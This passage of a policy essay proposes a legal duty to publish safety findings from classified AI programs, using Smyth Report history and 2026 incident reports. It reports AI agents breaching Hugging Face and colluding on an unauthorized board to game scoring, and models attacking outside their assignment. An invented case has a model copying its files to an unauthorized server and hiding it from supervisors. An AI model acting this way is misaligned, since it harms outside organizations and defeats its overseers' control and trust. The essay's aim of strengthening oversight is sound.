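- The information was important for understanding the project, or was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
- Competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out from existing knowledge and the fact that the project had succeeded.
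- It had no real bearing on producing atomic bombs, or fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

Quist says that information had to meet one condition in each part. But the text he reprints has "or" between the second and third parts, which would make the rule more lenient, and Wellerstein's summary fits that reading. Under either reading, Smyth had to leave out how to build a bomb.

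The last condition is useful for AI because it depends on how much work a disclosure would save a rival. By that standard, officials could publish many safety findings about a secret model. For example, a competent laboratory can discover for itself within a year that models sometimes cheat on tests.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, found that Smyth's editors removed the work on bomb design, including implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core. They also removed plutonium metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Hanford, the site that produced the plutonium, used a fifth of the project's resources but got two paragraphs in the report.

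What remained was mostly physics, and readers came away thinking that physicists had built the bomb almost alone. Elyse Graham calls the book "brilliantly misleading" in her Princeton Alumni Weekly article *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*. The physicist Frank von Hippel disagrees in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*. Smyth did warn in the preface to his report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), that secrecy had affected its "general emphasis". And Wellerstein thinks Smyth's own interests as a physicist contributed to the imbalance. Still, a public account can be accurate in every sentence and leave a false impression. An AI report that described a program's safety policies but omitted its test failures would have the same problem.

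### What the Soviet Union learned

Soviet officials had the Smyth Report translated and distributed it widely. In a talk published by the Carnegie Council (2010), the historian Michael Gordin argued that open sources gave the Soviet program most of what it needed, such as how many plants to build and the basic order of the processes. Spies supplied about a thousand pages of additional material. The crucial fact in that material, which Smyth's editors had kept out of the report, was that a plutonium bomb needed implosion. The simple "gun" design, which fires one piece of material into another, would not work with plutonium.

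So the rules protected an important technical detail but released something like a road map. In *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011) quote the physicist Leo Szilard, who said the report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel". Barton Bernstein cautions in the same discussion that nobody knows exactly how much the report accelerated the Soviet bomb, because much of that program's history is still secret. The gap between Groves's forecast and the first Soviet test doesn't measure the report's effect, because Groves had underestimated Soviet scientists. He had come to expect that they would need twenty years, and they tested a bomb in August 1949.

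The Smyth Report deserves less blame because Hiroshima had already shown that an atomic bomb was possible, and Stalin knew about the American project from his spies. Secrecy can also reveal information. During the war, American and British physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that his paper had drawn no response in American journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Something similar happened with the Smyth Report. Its first printing mentioned that an unforeseen effect had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. Officials deleted the sentence from the September 1945 edition, but it appeared in the Russian translation, which was based mainly on that edition.

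For AI, a broad overview may help a rival more than some of the technical details that officials instinctively black out, especially when it covers how to build a powerful system. A report on what went wrong with a system is less useful to a rival trying to build one, although it can still warn them away from an approach that doesn't work.

### Sorting AI safety findings

In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to lead a committee on what else to declassify. The committee sorted the project's research by topic into three groups: release now, possibly release, and keep secret. It also recommended giving each reviewer only part of the guide, because the full list would reveal the shape of the project. The committee thought there were probably good reasons to control much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years, but it believed such control would weaken the country "disastrously"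 over perhaps twenty years.

The table sorts AI safety findings in a similar way. Its last column is a judgment about typical cases, and an unusual finding could deserve different treatment.

| What the finding reveals | What the public gains | What a rival gains | Could officials publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program exists | Lawmakers and voters can ask about it | A reason to start its own program or spy on this one | Usually, without naming sites |
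| A model crossed a capability threshold | Time to prepare defenses | Proof that the capability is achievable | Yes if public models have crossed it too, otherwise perhaps after a delay |
| Number and severity of incidents | A sign of whether problems are growing | Little from one total, more from a long and detailed series | Usually, in broad categories |
| Failure of alignment or control | A warning that may also apply to commercial models | A weakness to exploit or a mistake to avoid | The type of failure and the response, but not what triggers it |
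| Test methods | A way to judge what the results mean | Help in passing or evading the tests | The general design, but not the questions |
| Working attack details | Little, except for people who maintain the affected software | A usable weapon | Not before those people have fixed the problem |
| Training methods | Little, unless commercial developers use the same method | Help in building a comparable model | Rarely |

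Findings about capability thresholds are the hardest case because those that would most benefit the public could also do the most harm. If a secret model can break into hospital networks and no public model can, hospitals badly need a warning, but rivals would also learn from it what they could build. Officials could warn hospitals to prepare for better attacks without saying that a government model prompted the advice. This would protect patients but leave voters unaware of what their government had built.

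Publishing findings about failures of alignment or control has a better balance of benefit to harm. A citizen who reads that a model disabled its own monitoring can understand the danger without knowing which instruction prompted it. Helping a rival might even be desirable here. If foreign engineers learn that a common training method makes models deceptive and stop using it, they are less likely to lose control of a model that could also do damage in other countries. But they would also have a more reliable model, which their government could use against the United States. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on whether one fears a rival's accidents more than its deliberate attacks.

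Test methods are easier to separate into parts that can be published and parts that can't. Testers can explain that they gave a model a chance to cheat and watched whether it did, while keeping the particular tasks secret. Without some explanation, a reader can't tell whether a low failure rate means the model was safe or the test was easy. The government has been more secretive about its cyber tests, classifying both the benchmarks and the thresholds.

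### What companies and evaluators published in 2026

Developers and outside evaluators published several findings in 2026 that a classified program might have kept secret. The most detailed concerned an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber capabilities broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on August 26.

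METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. Some 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

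From these facts, the public can learn how large the failure was, which safeguard failed and what goals the agents seemed to pursue. None of them explains how to repeat the break-in or train similar agents. A rival does learn that OpenAI's isolation failed, but so does every other laboratory that relies on the same kind of isolation.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and disclosed how often its attacks succeeded. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software that others relied on. It completed the attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6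 Sol. These percentages show that the problem had grown, but they would not help anyone carry out the attack.

Developers' own reports show a similar division. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that the model had reached "Critical", a danger level in its safety policy, for cyber capabilities, but it limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a report on the two models' capabilities and risks, Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". However, it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Readers can understand that judgment without seeing the dangerous answers behind it, but they cannot check it.

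Companies withhold more than attack details. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April. It named two of the models and described the third only as internal, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September the public learned from a newspaper that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

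These examples are encouraging but imperfect evidence that a secret program could publish such findings safely. The companies were discussing models that they sold or planned to sell, so they rarely had to reveal that a model existed. Hugging Face had already made its intrusion public, but a victim of a secret government model might never learn who had attacked it. The companies also chose what to release, so we can't tell from their reports whether the findings they withheld were safe to publish. A few months is also too short a time to know whether a rival benefited, and historians still haven't settled that question for the Smyth Report. The examples do show that people can describe serious failures of control in useful detail without publishing the means to reproduce them.

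### One finding in three versions

In an invented example, a classified program is testing a model that searches for software flaws. In 36 of 400 test runs, the model copies its files to a server it has no permission to use and leaves this out of its report to its supervisors. The copies reach a less protected network twice. Investigators trace the behavior to a training reward for finishing quickly, which an engineer had warned about two months earlier. The program pauses and retrains the model, and the behavior then appears in 4 of 400 runs.

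Officials could publish a bare count:

> Classified AI programs recorded three serious control incidents this year, compared with one last year.

A citizen learns that incidents have happened and that their number is rising, but can't tell whether a model deleted a few files or tried to escape its supervisors. The count also depends on a definition of "incident" that the public can't see. Officials could count the 36 runs as one incident, as 36, or as two if they included only the copies that reached the other network. A rival learns that such programs exist and have some problems, which it had probably assumed.

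A summary of the risk would tell readers much more:

> During tests, a model used for cybersecurity copied its files without permission 36 times and did not report this to its supervisors. Some copies reached a less protected network. Officials paused the tests and retrained the model. The behavior is now rarer but has not stopped.

Citizens can now see why the incident matters and ask why testing resumed before the behavior had stopped. A rival learns that the government has a cyber model that can act on its own, and that copies of the model's files have been on a more exposed network. Officials should therefore delete those copies and secure the network before publishing. But the summary leaves out the engineer's warning, so readers would not know it existed.

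The third version is the investigators' own report, with the server, the network and the training reward blacked out. It would probably keep the warning, which reveals nothing about how the model works once officials remove the technical explanation. Citizens could see that managers had a chance to prevent the incident. They could also see where officials had removed text, and ask a cleared committee to check those passages. A rival would also learn more, including the dates of the tests, the order of events and some idea of how the program investigates its failures.

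Publishing more than one version of a finding can let a rival combine them to recover redacted information. Suppose officials black out the number of test runs in the report but leave in the share of runs in which the behavior occurred, 9 percent. If the summary includes the number of occurrences, 36, a rival can work out that there were 400 runs. That figure may not matter much, but the same arithmetic could expose one that does, so reviewers need to check each version against everything already published.

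## What would a public reporting duty for classified AI development contain?

No federal law would require officials to publish any of the three versions of that invented finding. Several researchers have proposed ways to make secret AI work accountable, and members of Congress introduced a series of AI bills in 2026. Most of these proposals would give more information to Congress or regulators. The few that would inform the public don't specify who writes the public text or what happens when officials withhold it.

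### What others have proposed

In her book *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that AI makes national security decisions doubly hard to oversee. Classification already hides them from outsiders, and the officials who use an AI system often can't tell how it reached its recommendation. She suggests that Congress regulate high-risk uses of AI through a law modeled on the one for covert action. In a Just Security essay of the same name, she writes that if Congress can't agree on such a law, it should at least require reports to Congress on the use of AI, as it does for offensive cyber operations.

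Deeks gives the public a smaller part. In the essay, people can express their views on unclassified AI, and those views may influence companies that sell similar tools to the government. The book goes further, according to *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), and calls for "radical transparency" about how officials intend to use AI. The military would tell the public why it uses AI in its decisions and how it will comply with international law. Faiza Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's national security program, warns that such explanations could be boilerplate. They would also describe intentions, so a reader might never learn that a model had failed.

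Patel comes closest to proposing a declassification duty for AI. She suggests that Congress could require a declassification review, or unclassified summaries, of the yearly AI inventories that agencies had to compile under President Biden's 2024 memorandum. She also wants declassification reviews of important FISA court rulings on the use of AI in surveillance. The memorandum itself required the officials who oversaw AI at each agency to write yearly reports and release unclassified versions as far as practicable. President Trump has since rescinded the memorandum, so Congress would have to require the inventories as well as their publication.

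Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, is more worried about secrecy inside companies. In his 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it exists, and he expects them to hide AGI for longer. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.

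Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their best internal test results once a model reaches a set benchmark score. They would also publish a safety case explaining why they don't think they are endangering the public. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models, and employees could criticize the safety case online without having their posts vetted. He admits that some bad actors would learn things sooner. But he expects the Chinese government to find out most of it by spying, and points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He is not confident in these particular recommendations.

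A classified program couldn't give ten thousand researchers access to its model or let its staff post freely. The benchmark trigger and the safety case would be easier to adapt.

*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, recommends that agencies log all their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Forethought also wants to give whistleblowers in national security agencies more freedom to talk to Congress and to expand the role of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. These measures would mainly inform overseers, although Forethought also encourages outside groups to request the government's AI records systematically under FOIA.

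The 2026 bills deal mainly with companies. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) covers three more ambitious bills, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER acts, which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER's sponsor has been revising it to expand incident reporting and to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico.

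Other bills would give the government more safety information. One would let federal evaluators ask developers how much AI-assisted development happens without human review, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports. The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* mentions no duty to publish the results. If the NSA classified them, the bill would add to the safety findings that the public can't read.

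As far as these accounts show, nobody has proposed a detailed duty to declassify safety findings from secret AI programs. Drafting one could be useful even before Congress is ready to pass it. Forethought thinks a government-led AI project would probably take shape during a crisis, when officials tend to use whatever plans already exist. It also notes that Congress has to pass defense and intelligence bills every year, and that adding a provision to one is easier than passing a separate law.

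### Where the comparison with court rulings breaks down

The duty to publish FISA court rulings is the obvious model. Patel cites it as evidence that the government can tell the public more about long-hidden programs than people assume. But a ruling is unusually easy to publish because it is a finished, dated document written by an independent judge. A safety finding may begin as an odd result in a test log, and a later test may show that it was a mistake.

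AI test findings are also much more numerous than FISA court decisions. The court decides a few hundred applications a year, while testers can run one model thousands of times in a day. Patel sees a similar problem with reports to Congress, because notification laws assume separate, identifiable actions, but some military AI systems may run continuously. Someone therefore has to decide which events to report.

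The most important difference from FISA court opinions is that an AI program writes its own findings. A FISA court judge has no stake in the surveillance program and must rule on each application the government submits. An AI program's testers depend on its managers for their jobs, and managers who would rather not know whether a model deceives people can cancel the test. A law that only required publication would reward managers for canceling tests.

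The public's claim is also slightly weaker, because citizens have less right to know every fact about a weapon or an intelligence tool than to know the law. But some safety findings concern dangers to people outside the program, who have as much reason to want a warning as the neighbors of a nuclear weapons plant.

### What a program would have to report

The provision that follows is an illustration. No legislator has proposed it, and a drafter could reasonably change its numbers. It would cover any classified program that builds or tests a frontier model, including work that a company does for the government. It starts with what testers must write down:

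> Evaluators shall record a safety finding when a model deceives its supervisors, evades a safeguard, gains access to a system outside the program, or crosses a capability threshold that the agency filed before the test. Officials shall also record any decision to cancel a planned safety test or proceed against an evaluator's written advice.

The second sentence is there because officials can avoid bad news by not running the tests. Evaluators would record a model's repeated failure as one finding and state how often it happened, so that nobody could lower the total by redefining an incident. In the earlier example, they would record one finding covering 36 runs. The decision to carry on after the engineer's warning would be a second finding if an evaluator had put the warning in writing.

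Most findings would be minor, and someone would have to pick out the important ones. Under the surveillance law, the executive branch makes that choice about rulings in its own cases. This clause gives it to outsiders:

> A board of five cleared members, none of whom works for an AI program, shall receive each finding within 14 days and decide within a further 30 days whether it is significant. A finding is significant if it shows a danger to people outside the program, a possible violation of law, or a fault that commercial models may share. If the board does not decide in time, the finding counts as significant.

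According to Patel, Deeks also suggests an expert board, possibly modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The last sentence of the clause is there because that board recently lost its quorum. If a president left the new board empty, every finding would count as significant, and the agencies would have to prepare all of them for release. That gives the president a reason to fill the seats, though not necessarily with people who will challenge the agencies.

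### Deadlines, redactions and summaries

> The agency shall publish a significant finding within 90 days after evaluators record it. The President may postpone publication by 90 days at a time by signing a public notice that states the general reason.

This clause is meant to prevent a repeat of the missed deadline of 2026, when outsiders couldn't prove that the time had run out and nobody had to sign anything. Ninety days is half the time allowed for court rulings, but more than twice the 37 days OpenAI took in 2026 to publish its report on the Hugging Face attack after discovering that its agents were probably responsible. A classified program has to consult more agencies, but if Kokotajlo is right about the gap between a capability and its announcement, a much longer deadline would mean that the public mostly read about models the program had already replaced.

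Some findings will still be uncertain after 90 days. Officials could report them as uncertain and publish a correction if later tests produce different results. Waiting until everyone is sure would give the program an easy excuse for delay.

> A published finding shall state the type of failure, roughly how often it occurred, whether it affected anyone outside the program, whether anyone had warned of it, and what officials did in response. Officials may redact other passages if releasing them would cause identifiable damage to national security, and shall mark each redaction with the type of information removed and the reason.

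The duty would set a minimum list of facts that must be published, which the surveillance law does not. Congress would decide in advance that these facts are safe to publish, as it did with the total intelligence budget. That decision is harder for AI, because a budget is one familiar number and nobody can foresee every kind of AI failure. Some findings about new capabilities would be too dangerous to describe even in outline, and the President would have to sign a postponement for those.

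The rule about marking redactions comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) explains that the act took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires large developers to report on their safety standards and on catastrophic risks. A developer may redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing that information, and it must keep the full text for five years.

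SB 53 is stricter than the surveillance law on this point, because section 1872 doesn't require officials to explain individual redactions. An investigator could also later compare the retained full text with the public version, which may discourage a developer from hiding something merely embarrassing. But nobody has to make that comparison, and the developer writes the justification itself. SB 53 also can't force disclosure about a classified program, since a developer could redact whatever federal secrecy rules covered. Under the model provision, the board would have the full text and could challenge a redaction before publication.

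> The board shall write an unclassified summary of each significant finding. It shall publish the summary if the agency misses the deadline or redacts so much that readers cannot learn the required facts. Only the President may stop publication, by signing a notice of postponement.

Under the surveillance law, the Attorney General summarizes rulings in cases that the Justice Department argued, and officials can avoid writing a summary by releasing a fully redacted page. The clause closes both gaps. The board would prepare its summary before the deadline, so the public would still get it if the review stalled.

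A president might object that Congress can't let a board decide what stays secret. The clause is meant to avoid that dispute by leaving the final decision to the president, as the law on the Kennedy assassination records did. The president could keep a finding secret indefinitely, but would have to sign that decision every three months.

### Counts, audits and lawsuits

> Each year the board shall publish, for all classified AI programs combined, how many findings were recorded, judged insignificant, published by the agency, summarized by the board, postponed, and overdue.

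This clause gives outsiders the total number of findings, whereas they have no such total for court rulings. Suppose the board reported 60 findings and judged 45 of them insignificant. Of the other 15, agencies published nine, the board summarized three, the President postponed two, and one was overdue. Readers would know that three significant findings were missing and whom to ask about them.

ODNI may report some small surveillance figures only as "fewer than 500". Applying that exception here would make the count useless, because the small numbers are the ones readers need. Publishing only combined, annual figures would make it harder for a rival to tell how fast any one program was growing. This protection would be weak if there were only one or two programs, and the board might then have to publish the figures every two years.

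> Programs shall keep complete test logs for ten years. The Government Accountability Office shall examine a random sample each year, including tests that produced no finding, and publish an estimate of how many failures evaluators did not record.

The FBI's totals left out filtered searches because its system hadn't logged them, so an audit of the recorded searches couldn't find them. Checking a sample of the tests for which no problem was reported can catch similar gaps. The logs would be enormous, and Forethought suggests using other AI systems to flag suspicious behavior in them. That would help, but an AI reviewer might overlook faults it shares with the tested model, so people would still have to read part of the sample.

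Governments are starting to require outside checks on companies. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. California will have a registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Commercial auditors may not be able to audit a classified program. Representative Josh Gottheimer, sponsor of the bill on NSA reviews, says outside testing organizations lack the clearances to replace government reviewers. GAO staff can get clearances, and they work for Congress, so the program's managers couldn't replace them after a bad report.

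> Any person may ask the federal district court in Washington to order the release of an overdue finding, summary or count. The court shall rule within 60 days on whether the deadline has passed without a signed postponement. It shall not decide whether publication would be safe.

The last clause settles whether private groups can enforce the duty at all, a question that the FOIA cases on court rulings left open. Judges are reluctant to second-guess officials' predictions of harm, so under the clause they would only have to check a date and a signature. Plaintiffs would still have to show an injury. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue because they couldn't get information they believed the law required a lobbying group to disclose. The Court has since become stricter about which injuries count, and the government would probably dispute that the plaintiffs had been injured.

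### Could officials redefine the thresholds?

Officials who don't want to report that a model has crossed a threshold could move the threshold. Outsiders might not notice if the thresholds were classified, as those for commercial models already are. An agency could also replace a hard test with an easier one, or split one capability into several narrower ones that no model has reached.

The provision partly addresses this by requiring the agency to file each threshold before the test. Congress could also apply new thresholds only to later models and require agencies to report results under both the old and new thresholds for two years. ODNI did something similar when the FBI changed how it counted searches, giving totals under both methods.

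Agencies will sometimes have good reasons to revise a threshold, because tests go out of date quickly as models improve. The board could judge those reasons, but the public couldn't while the thresholds were classified. An agency could also set the thresholds too high from the start. The other triggers, such as a model deceiving its supervisors, help here because they apply whatever the model scores on a benchmark.

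### Could a summary mislead?

A reassuring summary may leave the public worse informed than no summary would. In October 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies published an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, alongside a classified estimate for Congress. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public paper had dropped many of the phrases, such as "we judge", that marked claims as judgments rather than facts, and had left out one dissent. Readers therefore thought the agencies were more certain than they were.

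That effect required no false statements, and an AI program could produce it the same way. A summary could truthfully say "The model passed 391 of 400 safety tests" and omit that the model disabled its monitoring in the other nine. The provision reduces the risk by not letting the program write the summary and by requiring the summary to state the type of failure. It could go further and let any evaluator who disagrees attach a short unclassified dissent, which is about as close as a classified program could come to Kokotajlo's idea of employees criticizing the safety case in public. Committee members who have read the full finding could also complain to the board.

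These checks would probably prevent the worst distortions. They wouldn't prevent a bland account whose sentences are all true, because the board's members could also come to prefer calm wording, especially if they relied on the agencies for information.

### Could officials release only what suits them?

Officials who can declassify at will may do so for political advantage. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, declassified a House Intelligence Committee report about U.S. intelligence agencies' finding that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election. Current and former officials criticized the decision in the *Washington Post*. An opinion piece from the American Enterprise Institute treated their comments as an attempt to undercut her. Outsiders could read only what she had chosen to release, so they had trouble judging who was right.

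Officials in an AI program might announce that a model had found a dangerous flaw in the electricity grid but not disclose the model's attempts to escape supervision. A duty to report every significant finding within 90 days makes this harder, but officials could still announce the grid finding first and win a budget vote before they had to disclose the escape attempts.

Courts handle a similar problem by generally letting one side in a trial add any part of a document that fairness requires the jury to consider alongside the part the other side introduced. Congress could adopt a version of this rule, so that when officials voluntarily declassified a result about a model, the board could immediately publish summaries of its other significant findings about that model. Officials could get around the rule by leaking good news anonymously, and a president could postpone bad news until after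 a vote. The rule therefore only partly answers the objection, although the signed notice would at least show that the president was withholding something.

### Would evaluators write less candidly?

Evaluators who expect the public to read their findings may write more cautiously. They might write "the model's reporting diverged from expectations" instead of "the model lied to us". Managers might also ask evaluators to discuss problems in person before recording anything. If that happened, the people running the program would also be less well informed, and the reporting duty would have made the model more dangerous.

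There are reasons to doubt that the effect would be large. The Pentagon's weapons testers and the nuclear safety board wrote blunt public reports for decades. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* explains that secrecy also lowers the quality of the work, because fewer people see a policy before officials adopt it, and officials can more easily hide their missteps afterwards. Patel thinks that requiring detailed disclosures would strengthen an agency's internal overseers, because the agency would almost certainly have to involve them in the writing. An evaluator whose managers are ignoring her might welcome a law that requires her to put the problem in writing.

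However, the weapons testers and the nuclear board were judging other people's work, while a program's evaluators would be describing failures their own colleagues had caused. Aviation offers a better precedent. Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before publishing anything, and those who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty. An AI law could similarly keep evaluators' names out of published findings, protect people who report their own errors, and leave internal debates about what to do unpublished. It could punish only those who knew of a failure and didn't record it.

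This is the hardest of the four objections to settle in advance, because nobody has tried such a duty on a secret AI program. The logs would provide some protection, since they record what the model did no matter how guardedly the evaluator describes it. But they wouldn't record suspicions an evaluator had not yet tested, and a team that had learned to keep its suspicions to itself could miss a serious problem without breaking any rule.
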